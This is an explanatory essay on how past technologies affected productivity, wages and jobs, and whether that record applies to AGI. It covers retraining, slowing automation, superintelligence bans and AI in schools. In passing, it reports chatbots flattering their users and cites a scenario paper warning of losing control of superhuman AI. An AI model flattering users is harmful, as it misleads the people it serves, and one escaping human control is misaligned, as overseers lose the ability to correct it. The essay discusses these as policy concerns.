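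Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimated the missing investment for the United States from share prices. If investors value a firm at much more than its buildings and machines are worth, the difference may be know-how. After adjusting for the know-how that went with computer hardware and software, they estimated that total factor productivity was 15.9% higher than the official figure at the end of 2017. But a high share price can also reflect a monopoly or overoptimistic investors, so the estimate could be too large.

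In Brynjolfsson's J-curve model, some gains arrive early but don't show up in the statistics, whereas in David's account of the factories the gains themselves arrived late. Both accounts predict disappointing figures at the start, but the figures would also be disappointing if the technology weren't very useful. A government that trains its whole workforce in AI should expect measured productivity to dip while people are in class, so it will need another measure to find out whether the training is working.

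### Wages in Britain during the Industrial Revolution

Even when output rises, pay may not rise with it for decades. Robert Allen found in *Engels' Pause* (2009) that output per worker in Britain rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, while the real wage, meaning pay adjusted for prices, rose by 12%. Over the next sixty years, output per worker rose by 90% and the real wage by 123%. Allen named the earlier period after Friedrich Engels, who described the misery of Manchester's workers in the 1840s.

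A 12% rise over sixty years is about 0.2% a year. Someone who started work in 1790 and stopped in 1830 would have seen the average wage rise by about 8%. Some people did much worse than the average, such as the hand-loom weavers, whose trade the power loom destroyed.

In Allen's model, new machinery made scarce capital more valuable, so profits took a growing share of national income. Owners reinvested those profits, and once they had built up enough capital, wages began to keep pace with output. On this view, the pause in wage growth helped finance industrialisation, but most of the workers who bore the cost had died by the time wages caught up.

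Historians disagree about how much wages rose. Allen relied on a series by Charles Feinstein, who found in 1998 that working-class living standards improved by less than 15% between the 1780s and the 1850s. Peter Lindert and Jeffrey Williamson had earlier estimated that the real wages of manual workers nearly doubled between 1820 and 1850. Both estimates used many of the same pay records. They differed largely because of prices, since nobody knows exactly what families paid for rent, clothes and food, or how much of each they bought. Most series are also based on daily pay, so historians have to assume how many days people worked. Jane Humphries and Jacob Weisdorf (2019), in *Unreal Wages?*, avoided this by using the pay of workers on annual contracts, and found that incomes had begun to grow much earlier.

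Nicholas Crafts (2022) raises a different objection in *Slow Real Wage Growth during the Industrial Revolution*, arguing that workers' living standards lagged even though employers were not taking a much bigger share of income. Workers spent most of their pay on food and housing, while their employers sold things like cloth, which was getting cheaper. Measured against the prices of what the economy produced, wages rose about as fast as output per worker, and labour's share of national income changed little.

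Allen's and Crafts's explanations imply different remedies. If Allen is right, taxing profits could have spread the gains, at the risk of slowing the investment that eventually raised wages. If Crafts is right, cheaper food would have done more, but Parliament kept grain expensive by restricting imports until 1846. Britain was also at war with France for most of the period from 1793 to 1815, and England's population roughly doubled between 1780 and 1840, which would have held wages down even without machines.

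Education is unlikely to have ended the pause, because schooling became compulsory throughout England and Wales only in 1880, four decades after wages had started to catch up.

### Telephone operators

The British figures are averages for a whole country over sixty years and reflect many causes. In *Answering the Call of Automation*, James Feigenbaum and Daniel Gross (2024) isolated the effect of one machine and followed the people it replaced. In the early twentieth century, American telephone operators connected calls by hand. Most were young women, for whom this work was one of the most common jobs. Between 1920 and 1940, AT&T installed automatic switches in over half of the national network.

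AT&T switched cities to automatic exchanges in different years, so Feigenbaum and Gross could compare cities that had just switched with those that still used operators. The comparison is close to an experiment, as long as the company didn't choose cities for reasons related to young women's job prospects. After a city switched, the number of women aged 16 to 25 working as operators immediately fell by 50–80%.

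Young women who reached working age after the switch arrived were no less likely to have a job than those in other cities. Growth in secretarial and other office work, and in service jobs such as restaurant work, made up for the lost operator jobs. But women who were already operators when the switch arrived were more likely than operators elsewhere to be in a lower-paid occupation or not working ten years later. The comparison with other operators matters because many women at the time left work when they married, whether or not their city had the new machine.

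AT&T knew the date of each conversion well in advance and tried to limit dismissals by moving staff and hiring temporary operators, but advance warning did not protect everyone. The operators had no retraining programme, so this study can't show whether teaching them a new trade would have done more, though trials of modern retraining can test that idea.

The case also shows how a technology that spreads slowly can feel sudden to workers. Inventors had automatic switches by about 1890, but AT&T didn't retire its last manual exchange until 1978. For an operator, though, the change came on the night her exchange switched to automatic equipment. A national adoption curve is a poor guide to how much notice one worker in one town will get.

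### The American high school movement

Younger women may have been able to move into office work partly because many more of them had been to high school. About 9% of young Americans graduated from high school in 1910, rising to about 51% by 1940. In *The Race between Education and Technology* (2008), Claudia Goldin and Lawrence Katz argue that this expansion allowed the country to use the new technologies of the time and share the gains more widely.

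*The Race between Education and Technology*, by Claudia Goldin and Lawrence Katz, describes a race in which technology raises the demand for educated workers while schools raise the supply. When demand grows faster, educated people earn more relative to everyone else and inequality increases; the gap narrows when supply grows faster. In the first half of the twentieth century, electric machinery, modern offices and the chemical industry all needed people who could read a manual, follow a diagram or do algebra. Yet the extra pay from each year of schooling fell between 1915 and mid-century, as one would expect if the supply of educated workers was growing faster than demand.

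Other changes could also explain the narrower gap. The end of mass immigration reduced the supply of unskilled workers. Unions grew stronger, the federal government introduced a minimum wage in 1938, and wartime controls on pay favoured low earners. Goldin and Katz make a good case that education contributed, since the premium had been falling before most of those changes, but we can't observe what would have happened without the schools.

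The high school movement owed little to national planning. Thousands of local districts built the schools and paid for them out of local taxes, often in small, prosperous towns in the Midwest and West. Parents could see that office jobs paid well and wanted their children to qualify for them. Goldin and Katz estimate that laws on compulsory schooling and child labour explain at most about 5% of the growth in enrolment. During the Depression, some teenagers stayed in school more because they couldn't find jobs than because of any curriculum reform. Local control also allowed many districts in the South to provide no high school for Black children.

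American high schools taught mostly general subjects. Pupils took English, mathematics, history and science, and some also took typing or bookkeeping, while many European systems sorted children early into academic study or an apprenticeship. General education takes more years but transfers more easily between jobs, which is an advantage when nobody knows which jobs will exist. The American record is weaker evidence for lessons about a particular machine, because high schools taught very few of them.

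The United States took thirty years, from 1910 to 1940, to raise its high-school graduation rate from 9% to 51%. Even then, most workers had left school before the change. For example, a worker aged 45 in 1940 had been of high-school age around 1910.

### Engineers and the rise of countries

In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, Jeffrey Ding (2024) argues that the advantage from a general-purpose technology goes to the country that spreads it through its whole economy, and that this requires many ordinary engineers who can adapt it to local uses. Many historians and strategists concentrate instead on who invents the technology or dominates the newest industry.

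Ding discusses three main cases. In the Industrial Revolution, France had excellent scientists, but Britain had more mechanics who could build and repair iron machinery. Before the First World War, Germany led in chemicals and advanced research, while American colleges trained many more mechanical engineers of average quality, and manufacturers across the country adopted machine tools. In the 1980s, Japan seemed about to overtake the United States by dominating electronics, but American universities trained far more people in software and computing, and American firms in other industries made better use of computers.

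Britain's experience with electricity gives Ding some support. According to *The False Start*, British investors who stayed in the business after a stock-market crash in 1882 put more money into supplying electricity than into developing equipment. When the country began to electrify in earnest after 1888, few of its engineering firms could do the work, and progress was slow and expensive. But this shortage had financial causes, and additional engineering graduates might not have found jobs.

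It is also hard to show which cause was decisive in Ding's cases, because there are three transitions to explain and at least as many possible causes. Colleges train more engineers where industry is already hiring them, so skills may partly result from a technology's spread. The United States also had a huge domestic market and cheap raw materials, and Japan's growth collapsed after a financial bubble burst around 1990. Ding's strongest evidence is the comparison of countries that were good at research but slow to spread its results, because they are hard to explain with a theory based on invention alone.

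"Broad skills" in this argument means a broad base of technical people. The argument supports expanding ordinary engineering courses, perhaps at the expense of elite research institutes. It does not show that a country gains by training every citizen, and it is not evidence on whether children should learn alongside machines.

### How much of it was planned

Most of the education that helped in these cases had some other purpose. In 1862 Congress gave the states land to fund colleges of agriculture and "the mechanic arts", which later trained many of the engineers Ding discusses. This was twenty years before an American factory had its first electric motor. Towns built high schools so that their children could get good jobs. The colleges and high schools both proved useful for technologies that their founders couldn't have foreseen, which is an argument for general education and a reason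 to doubt detailed forecasts of what pupils will need.

The deliberate decisions about electrification concerned money and infrastructure. According to David and Wright, political changes freed electricity companies from regulation by individual towns, which let them raise capital and build regional networks, and the price of power fell. In North Carolina, a power company invested in cotton mills to create customers for its electricity. An official in 1905 who wanted workers to benefit sooner might have achieved more by extending the grid than by offering classes on motors.

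In all the workplace cases, people took far longer to reorganise work than to invent the machine, and existing workers often lost out while others gained, though who gained varied from case to case. Operators lost out, but the next generation of women did not. In Britain, if Allen is right, the children of the first factory workers also had to wait for the gains. Electrification raised average pay in North Carolina's factories within a few years but widened the gaps between workers. Schooling seems to have mattered a lot in twentieth-century America and much less in early industrial Britain, perhaps because a textile mill needed fewer people who could read instructions than an office did.

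A planner can't average these results, because the job markets differed. Electrification came during a labour shortage, when employers had to compete for workers, whereas Britain industrialised while its population was growing rapidly. Younger women who might have become operators were lucky that offices were hiring. The state of the job market when a technology arrives may matter as much as what the technology does, and it is one of the hardest things to predict ten years ahead.

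All of these technologies also succeeded. Fink and colleagues deliberately chose technologies widely adopted in both rich and poor countries, because a failed technology leaves no adoption curve to measure. In the 1950s enthusiasts promised nuclear electricity too cheap to meter, and a town that had trained its teenagers for an economy built on it would have wasted much of the effort. The historical record can show how long people needed to adjust to technologies that arrived, but historians rarely study programmes that prepared people for ones that never did, so it can't show how common those programmes were.

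## Whether that record applies to AGI, and whether the pace can be managed

People who expect society to cope with AGI often argue from electricity, computers and other earlier technologies. Their argument has three premises:

1. Adoption will be slow, because organisations have to change before they gain much from a new technology.
2. New tasks will appear for people as machines take over old ones.
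3. The change will take long enough for workers to retrain, or at least for their children to train for something else.

If all three hold, better versions of today's schools, retraining and unemployment insurance may be enough. But any one of them could fail while the others hold. AI could spread slowly and still leave people with nothing new to do, or it could create plenty of new jobs faster than people can learn to do them.

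### Whether adoption will be slow

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI with electricity and expect its economic effects to take decades. They separate invention (new AI methods), innovation (products that use them) and adoption, and argue that each has its own speed limit. A better model doesn't change a hospital's procedures or the law on who may prescribe drugs. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they add that AI can't remove such limits by improving its own design, because the limits lie outside it. Their example is air traffic control, which still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology despite the enormous cost of not modernising it.

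They also warn that people don't necessarily use a technology just because they have access to it. Nearly a year after ChatGPT first offered "thinking" models, which work through a problem before answering, fewer than 1% of its users used one on any given day.

Figures for 2026 partly support the view that AI is spreading faster than earlier technologies did. The Banque de France's *L'IA s'installe dans les entreprises françaises* (2026) found that more than two thirds of French firms with at least 20 employees were using generative AI early in the year. That seems far quicker than the spread of electric motors through American factories. But a firm can count as a user if it does little more than draft emails with AI, whereas the motors had to drive the machines. Most of the French firms used general-purpose tools in departments such as administration and sales, and the effects so far were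 limited. The firms expected larger productivity gains within three years, along with a moderate loss of jobs. In the United States, about a quarter of businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures that *Fortune* reported in December 2026. The two figures aren't comparable, because the French survey left out the smallest firms.

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) expect much faster change, arguing that AI able to replace human researchers could produce a century of technological progress in a few years. But their claim is mainly about research, and most of the delay with electric motors came after the inventors had finished their work.

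AGI could shorten part of that later delay too. Factory owners waited because their old buildings still worked, but a firm can start using AI without a new building. Firms adopting computers spent years training staff and rewriting procedures, and an AGI could do much of the rewriting itself. But it couldn't grant itself a licence or make patients trust it. The economist Anton Korinek expects the speed to depend on competition, and suggests in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) that machines may replace consultants and car workers sooner than government employees.

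In the conference talk *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) now qualifies the argument from history, saying that the framework holds unless something breaks the continuity with the past, such as recursive self-improvement (AI that builds better AI). Narayanan still doesn't expect a single laboratory milestone to suddenly put everyone out of work. That is reasonable, but it means planners can't treat slow adoption as settled. That assumption is safest for hospitals, courts and schools, and weakest for work that people do entirely on a computer in a competitive industry.

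### Whether new work will appear for people

Earlier machines could do some tasks and not others, so people moved to the others. AGI by definition could do most intellectual tasks, including many of the new ones. Korinek expresses the difference with two equations for what an economy produces:

$$Y = A\,F(K, L) \quad \text{in the industrial age}$$

$$Y = A\,F(K, L + M) \quad \text{with AGI and capable robots}$$

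$Y$ is output, $A$ is technology, $K$ is capital such as buildings and equipment, and $L$ is human labour. $F$ is the rule that turns these inputs into output. In the first equation, a growing stock of capital makes labour scarcer and raises wages. In the second, $M$ stands for AI and robots that can do anything a worker can. An employer can add $M$ instead of $L$, so wages can't rise above what the machine costs. If AI can do a bookkeeper's yearly work for $3,000, an employer will pay a bookkeeper roughly $3,000 a year at most.

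The second equation assumes that machines are perfect substitutes for people, which is the point in dispute. Korinek therefore also describes four scenarios from a model he built with the economist Donghyun Suh. The scenarios differ in how hard human tasks can get and how quickly AI learns to do them.

| Scenario | Tasks left for people | Wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | There are always some, and automation is steady | Keep rising, while output grows by about 2% a year |
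| Bout of automation | AI takes over many tasks quickly, but some always remain | Collapse, then recover as capital accumulates |
| Baseline AGI | None after 20 years | Rise at first, then collapse before AI can do everything |
| Aggressive AGI | None after 5 years | Start to collapse in year 3 |

In this model, wages can fall even if people never run out of tasks, because automation can outpace the investment that makes the remaining tasks valuable. Korinek accepts the common reply that people and machines will always gain from trading with each other, since each will be relatively better at something, but points out that this doesn't determine how much people will earn from the trade.

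Korinek expects some work to remain. Some of it would last only until machines pick up unwritten know-how, customers come to trust them and laws change. Other roles, such as therapist, athlete, priest or overseer of AI, could last longer because people want a human in them. Korinek doesn't estimate how many people these roles could employ. People will pay to watch only a limited number of athletes, so it would be rash to assume that such jobs could replace most office work.

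Some new work seems to be appearing so far. SmarterArticles' *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (2026) describes a YouGov survey of 1,250 American workers, which the sociologist Jeffrey Dixon commissioned that summer. About 3% said they had lost a job to AI since 2023, while about 6% said they had found one that didn't exist before AI. These figures rely on the workers' own judgment of the cause, and they leave out jobs that employers decided not to advertise. The survey also reflects the AI of 2026, which still left a lot for people to do, so it can't confirm that new work will keep appearing as AI improves.

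### Whether people will have time to retrain

When telephone exchanges became automatic, the existing operators lost out, but the young women who came after them found other work. With AI, young people may lose out first.

*No Widespread Displacement* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from ADP, a large payroll company, and finds no economy-wide loss of jobs linked to AI. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19% lower in June 2026 than if it had kept pace with employment of the same age group in less exposed occupations. The gap was 15% in July 2025. It came mostly from employers hiring fewer young people, and experienced workers had no comparable gap.

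The economists describe these as patterns rather than proof that AI caused them. The gap remains when they leave out technology firms or control for rising interest rates, but it shrinks when they account for education. It is also larger in their payroll sample than in national surveys, and some of the groups were already diverging before AI was widely used.

Other results seem to conflict with theirs. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, examined the official US household survey for June to August 2026, when new graduates look for work. Unemployment among recent graduates did not jump compared with earlier summers, and it did not rise significantly relative to older graduates or to young people without degrees. Counting graduates who wanted a job but weren't actively looking raised the rate by nearly two percentage points, but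 this broader rate did not increase significantly in 2026 either.

Both results could be right. A graduate who can't find a programming job and becomes a waiter lowers employment in an exposed occupation without adding to unemployment. The household survey also includes a limited number of recent graduates, so it could miss a modest rise in their unemployment.

The French data resemble the American payroll records. Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues (2026) find in *Generative AI*, a Banque de France post, that since late 2022 firms have cut permanent hiring of young people more in occupations exposed to AI. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* (2026) puts the study's estimate at 75,000 fewer permanent contracts a year for young people, and Journal du Net's *Les salariés en télétravail sont les premiers à être remplacés par l'IA* (2026) reports a 28% fall in junior hiring for office jobs.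 Firms that used AI intensively did not differ significantly from other firms in total employment. Fewer permanent contracts were also ending, which left firms with fewer vacancies to fill, so some of the fall in hiring could have happened without AI.

Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring, according to a November 2026 report by the news site Head Topics. Canadian employers also hired fewer young people for jobs with little exposure to AI, which suggests a wider cause, such as a weak economy.

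Together, the studies show that large job losses had not happened by mid-2026, but that AI has probably had some effect on the hiring of young people in the United States and France. If so, a programme that offers retraining only to people who have lost a job will miss many of those affected first, because they were never hired.

Retraining has a deeper limit if AI keeps improving, because it helps by moving people from work that is losing value to work that isn't. Anthropic (2026), which makes the Claude models, accepts in its economic policy framework that if AI becomes a general substitute for human labour, realistic combinations of retraining, job matching and help with moving may fail to restore stable full employment. It gives no model or estimate for this, but the logic is sound, since retraining can't lead to a job if AI does every job more cheaply. Even if AI hasn't reached that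 point, it may learn the new trade before the trainee does. Korinek expects that teaching a machine the unwritten parts of a job will usually be quicker than teaching another person, and every copy of the machine then has the skill.

### Releasing AI gradually

AI companies and governments have some influence over the pace. OpenAI has long argued for releasing systems in steps. In 2019 it published its language model GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months, starting with the smallest, while it watched for misuse. In *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), its chief executive, Sam Altman, argued that releasing gradually stronger systems lets people experience the benefits and drawbacks, governments write rules, and the company correct mistakes while the stakes are fairly low. He also thought that leading developers might at some point need to agree to limit how fast they increased the computing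 power used for new models.

Gradual release works only if institutions respond between one release and the next, and if adjusting to one system helps with its successor. The evidence that either has happened is thin. Narayanan and Kapoor report that the popularity of AI companions, and some of the harm from chatbots that flatter their users, surprised most observers. This supports OpenAI's view that a company can't foresee everything in the laboratory, but it also shows that several years of public releases had not prepared people for those harms. Some widely predicted harms, such as AI-driven manipulation of elections, had not materialised by then, but that could be because societies defended themselves or because the danger was smaller than people thought.

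A series of releases can also feel sudden to the people using them. Narayanan and Kapoor recall that the high prices and slow connections of dial-up internet gave people years to learn before they used it much. A chatbot company can give hundreds of millions of people a new ability on the same day, and each must then decide whether to use it. The low use of thinking models suggests the opposite problem, that the public learns very little from the release of a stronger system if hardly anyone tries it. A company that wants credit for giving society time should be able to name an institution that used the time and say what that institution changed.

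### The economic case for slowing automation

Two economics papers make a case for slowing automation that doesn't depend on AI being dangerous. In one of them, *Optimal Gradualism*, Nils Lehr and Pascual Restrepo argue that workers need time to move to new jobs. If a government can't fully compensate them, it can improve overall welfare by taxing automation and phasing out the tax as they move. The tax is temporary because society still wants automation's long-run gains.

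A simplified example, not from the paper, shows why the speed of dismissals matters. Suppose AI could replace 1,000 workers at a firm, and other employers can hire 200 of them at the end of each year. If the firm dismisses everyone at once, the first 200 wait one year for a job and the last 200 wait five, which adds up to 3,000 years without work. If it dismisses 200 people at the start of each year, everyone waits one year, for a total of 1,000 years.

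The slower schedule therefore avoids 2,000 years of unemployment, but the firm goes without 2,000 job-years of savings. If each year without work costs a worker $40,000 and automating a job saves the firm $10,000 a year, the workers gain $80 million from the delay and the firm loses $20 million. The example assumes that wages don't fall far enough for the firm to keep its staff.

Martin Beraja and Nathan Zorzi, in *Inefficient Automation*, add a reason to slow automation that applies even if a government doesn't want to reduce inequality. Displaced workers often can't borrow against the better pay they may earn later, so a dollar now is worth much more to them than to a firm with access to credit. Firms ignore this when deciding how quickly to automate, so they automate too fast.

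Putting this into practice is harder, because a tax office can identify an industrial robot but would struggle to tell which part of a software subscription replaces staff. Anthropic cites both papers in support of tax credits for firms that keep workers and move them into different roles, while acknowledging that credits can prop up unproductive firms and invite fraud. It would support regulations on the pace of displacement if unemployment reached about 10%. It argues that the rules would have to cover every firm, because a firm that slows down alone loses its market to the others. Anthropic sells the technology, and this condition lets it support slowing in principle while continuing at full speed for now. The unemployment rate could also rise late. If employers mainly stop hiring, some graduates will take worse jobs or give up looking, and neither group is counted as unemployed, though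 Anthropic also recommends watching wages and workforce participation.

Slowing automation loses much of its economic value if AI can fully substitute for workers. In the example, slowing helps because 200 new jobs open each year. Without those openings, it only postpones the workers' losses, and the firm forgoes larger savings as AI gets cheaper. Taxing the firm and paying the workers directly would then be simpler. Korinek (2026) reaches a similar conclusion in *Transformative AI*, a Bank of England lecture that draws on work with Joseph Stiglitz. He argues that steering technology towards uses that need workers is worthwhile when redistribution is costly, but becomes less powerful and less desirable as labour's role in the economy declines.

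### Delaying or banning superintelligence

Another reason some people give for delaying the most capable systems is that humanity might lose control of them. *AI 2040*, by Thomas Larsen, Daniel Kokotajlo and four others at the AI Futures Project, proposes Plan A, a scenario in which the United States and China agree in 2029 to stop racing and the world delays superintelligence until 2040. AI research becomes public so that countries can check on each other, and dozens of companies catch up with the leaders. Larsen and his coauthors expect companies otherwise to build AI smarter than people within one to ten years, which they think could lead to human extinction or leave a tiny group in control of the world. They recommend Plan A but don't predict that governments will adopt it.

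Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar went further in September 2026, when they introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the US Congress. The bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and pause the development of advanced AI. It has not become law. The magazine *Reason* objected in November that the bill would criminalise AI already in use.

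Narayanan and Kapoor argue that drastic measures against superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) accept that slowing down can provide valuable time but oppose making the status quo a goal in itself. They give the example of resistance to self-driving cars, which they say are safer than human drivers.

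The disagreement depends largely on how likely a catastrophe is. If superintelligence is decades away or impossible, a ban gives up benefits to prevent a harm that is remote or will never happen. If it is a few years away and nobody can control it, the lost benefits matter much less. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that their whole thesis could be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI achieves recursive self-improvement. Plan A is weak in a different way, because it requires rivals to agree and then detect cheating. It proposes making research public to address this, but no one has yet shown that doing so would expose a secret project.

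A delay would give more time to prepare the public, but the preparation would still be necessary. A child who starts school at six in 2029 would be 17 in 2040, so Plan A would give one generation of pupils time to go through a new curriculum. But most people working in 2040 would already have left school when the delay began. Companies would also keep building and selling AI short of superintelligence during those years, so jobs would keep changing. A programme sponsor can therefore support a delay while continuing to prepare, and the possibility that a bill might pass is not a reason to cancel preparations.

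### What to assume when planning

If adoption is slow, a planner can assume that most adults will have a decade or more to adjust, and that general education and long courses will pay for themselves. But not everyone will necessarily gain. British workers in the Industrial Revolution may have waited decades for wages to catch up with output, and individual offices can change suddenly even if the economy changes slowly. Support for young people looking for their first job makes sense now, whether or not AI is the main reason they are struggling.

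If AI changes work quickly but new jobs remain available, planners should assume that any particular skill may lose its value within a few years. Someone who gives up $40,000 in pay for a year-long course and then earns $8,000 a year more needs five years to break even. If AI takes over the new job after three years, that person has lost $16,000. Short courses tied to actual vacancies carry less risk, and people need income while they change jobs. Slowing automation is most useful in this scenario, because each year of delay gives more people time to move into a new job.

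If AGI can fully substitute for human workers, planners should assume that retraining cannot restore employment for most people and that they will need income from something other than wages. Education would still matter for citizenship, personal life and the few jobs that people insist a human do. A sponsor who promised students jobs after a course would be misleading them.

Who does the new work is a better early sign of which scenario is under way than wages alone, because wages rise before they collapse in Korinek's baseline AGI scenario. If employers create new kinds of tasks and hire people for them, the second premise still holds. If they give most new tasks to AI from the start, a planner should move money from retraining to income support before unemployment rises.

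## Teaching children and students

A child who started school at five in September 2026 will probably leave at 18 in 2039, so schools have to choose what to teach before anyone knows how much human work AI will replace. Proposals for schools often confuse three aims, which need different lessons and tests.

| Aim | Example | What would count as success |
|---|---|---|
| Learning about AI | A class checks a chatbot's account of a battle against other sources | Pupils catch more AI errors in unfamiliar tasks, without rejecting more correct answers |
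| Learning with AI | A pupil asks a chatbot to explain a step in algebra | Pupils do better than a comparison group on a later test without AI |
| Keeping skills that work without AI | Pupils plan and write an essay by hand | Pupils read, write and calculate unaided at least as well as earlier year groups did |

Pupils can use a chatbot every day without learning how it works or when it fails, so handing out accounts does not by itself teach AI literacy, though a district may call it that. Rostan's *Your AILit Framework is Here!* quotes a warning to this effect from the new international framework for schools. A pupil could also become very good at spotting AI's mistakes but get too little practice at writing.

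### What the international frameworks ask for

UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, published two AI competency frameworks in 2024. The one for students has 12 competencies in four areas: a human-centred mindset, ethics, AI techniques and applications, and the design of AI systems. Students start by understanding AI, then apply what they know, and finally create with it. The framework for teachers has 15 competencies and also covers teaching methods and teachers' professional learning.

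The OECD and the European Commission released the final version of their AI literacy framework in June 2026. The European Commission's *New AI Literacy Framework helps schools prepare learners* lists 19 competences in four domains: engaging with AI, creating with it, managing it and shaping it. Under the framework, the OECD and European Union's *Empowering Learners for the Age of AI* (2026), pupils should be able to recognise AI systems, evaluate what they produce and decide what part AI should play in daily life.

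UNESCO's framework covers building AI in more depth, which suits schools with computers and specialist staff. The OECD and the Commission wrote theirs for teachers of ordinary subjects, and some of its activities need no AI. Rowe (2026) explains in *Empowering Learners for the Age of AI*, a post introducing the final version, that pupils also learn when not to use AI, and that AI systems are not human and can't replace human care or relationships. David Vivancos wants children to grow up alongside humanoid AGIs and would have schools teach almost the opposite.

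More than 2,000 people from over 100 countries commented on the draft framework. Asking for comments is a good way to find out what teachers want and can use, but it doesn't show that pupils who follow the framework will handle AI any better.

The OECD plans to measure such skills in PISA, its international test of 15-year-olds, which will include media and AI literacy in 2029. Media and Learning's *PISA 2029 to assess students' Media and AI Literacy* reports that pupils will work in simulated social media and generative AI tools. *Navigating an Evolving Digital World*, by Vargas-Madriz, Piacentini and colleagues (2026), presents the first draft of the test's design. AILit Framework's *Shaping Future Success* describes the teaching framework and the test as complementary.

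Watching what pupils do is much better than asking how confident they feel. But a simulation shows how pupils behave when they know they are being tested, and they may be less careful at home the night before an essay is due. PISA also has no comparison group, so it can't show whether a country's AI lessons caused its high score. If the results take as long as those of PISA 2025, they will arrive in 2030, too late to guide the first courses. Some education researchers object to the test itself. They argue that governments will treat AI literacy as a priority because PISA measures it, before anyone has agreed on what it is or shown that pupils need it.

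Charles Fadel, who runs the Center for Curriculum Redesign, thinks AI literacy is too narrow a goal. *Why education systems need to anticipate the AGI revolution* argues that schools should teach adaptability and self-directed learning now, because some form of AGI is likely within a decade and schools are slow to change. History offers some support for this, since the general education of American high schools proved useful for technologies nobody had foreseen. But those schools taught English and algebra, which teachers knew how to teach and examine. Fadel cites no programme that has made pupils more adaptable.

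### National programmes and local bans

A 2025 study cited in Hürriyet Daily News' *OECD warns AI boosts grades but not lasting learning* found that 10 of 23 European countries had included generative AI in their education strategies.

China treats AI as something to study. Its education ministry issued guidance in 2025 under which primary pupils try out AI, lower-secondary pupils learn how it works, and older pupils build things with it. The ministry also told primary pupils not to work alone with tools that generate open-ended content. The city of Beijing has required at least eight hours of AI lessons a year since September 2025, about 1% of teaching time.

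Estonia's AI Leap programme, a partnership between the government and private donors, provides AI tools and trains teachers to use them. It started in the 2025–26 school year with about 20,000 upper-secondary pupils and 3,000 teachers, and the organisers planned to extend it to vocational schools and new year groups in 2026.

England is making changes through its general curriculum. After a review led by the education professor Becky Francis, the government said in November 2025 that it would replace the computer science exam for 16-year-olds with a broader one in computing, and teach pupils more about misinformation. It planned to start teaching the new curriculum in September 2028. A pupil who was 14 at the time of the announcement will have finished compulsory schooling by then, which illustrates how slowly a national curriculum can respond to a technology that changes every few months.

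School districts in the United States have taken opposite approaches to generative AI. Accelerate's *Classroom AI Is Finally Being Put to the Test* (2026) reports that Miami-Dade has given Google's Gemini to more than 105,000 high school students. *Education Week* reported in September 2026 that New York City had banned elementary and middle school students from using generative AI and that Los Angeles had announced a moratorium for all students.

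These policies are partly compatible, because schools can restrict children's use of AI and still teach them about it. China does this with generative AI for young children, and a New York teacher could do it with printed examples. A ban protects time for pupils to practise without AI during the school day, but it can't do much about homework. According to the OECD's *PISA 2025 Results (Volume I)*, 46% of pupils in OECD countries use chatbots at least weekly to help them learn.

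No trial has yet tested a school AI ban, but phone bans offer a rough comparison. In PISA 2025, 27% of pupils in schools that ban phones reported frequent digital distraction in science lessons, compared with 32% in schools with neither a ban nor guidelines for particular subjects. But the OECD's *Student school life and beyond* shows that countries where phone bans spread fastest after 2022 did not improve more in science or reading. A district that bans AI should therefore check whether the ban protects pupils' skills by testing their unaided work before and after, and comparing the results with a similar district's.

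### Trials of learning with AI

Researchers at Stanford University keep a collection of papers on AI in education, which held 1,686 by the end of June 2026. In their November 2026 review, Walker, Fesler and colleagues judged that only 52 of these gave strong evidence of cause and effect. The March edition, *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (Fesler, Martinez Claeys and colleagues, 2026), had 20 such papers, none of which tested students' use of AI in American schools. The November review added five that did. Most of the new papers still study university students and other adults, and few follow anyone for more than a few weeks.

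The review's main conclusion is that students tend to learn more when they use AI to give explanations, guide practice or comment on their work than when they have it do the work for them, though neither use helps consistently.

An early trial in Türkiye shows that pupils can do better while learning less. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues ran it in autumn 2023 and published it in 2025 as *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*. About 1,000 high school pupils had four 90-minute maths sessions over a semester. In each session, a teacher reviewed a topic, then the pupils practised on problems and took a test on similar ones with books and laptops closed.

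Bastani and colleagues randomly assigned classes to three kinds of practice. One group used only textbooks and notes. Another could also use "GPT Base", an ordinary chat window running GPT-4. The third had "GPT Tutor", which ran the same model with instructions to give hints without revealing the answer. Teachers had also given it the correct solution to each problem and the mistakes pupils often make.

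| Help during practice | Practice score, compared with the textbook group | Test score without AI, compared with the textbook group |
|---|---|---|
| GPT Base | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| GPT Tutor | 127% higher | About the same |

These are relative differences, so a pupil who would have scored 60 on the test after practising with a textbook would score about 50 after practising with GPT Base. Many pupils with GPT Base just asked for the answer, and they didn't realise that they had learned less. A teacher who saw only the practice scores would have thought both chatbots worked very well.

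The trial does not show exactly why GPT Tutor avoided the harm. GPT Base got only about half of the problems right, while GPT Tutor was given the solutions, so the benefit could have come from the hints, the accuracy or both. Current models would make far fewer mistakes in school maths, which removes one source of harm but also makes copying more tempting. Pupils who used GPT Tutor scored more than twice as high in practice as those with a textbook, but ended up no better at maths.

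Newer studies support the warning about having AI do the work. In a trial by Barcaui, summarised by Walker and colleagues, 85 Brazilian business students prepared a presentation with or without ChatGPT. The ChatGPT users spent 3.2 hours on it, compared with 5.8 for the others, and scored lower on a surprise test 45 days later. Some of the gap in scores may reflect less time spent studying.

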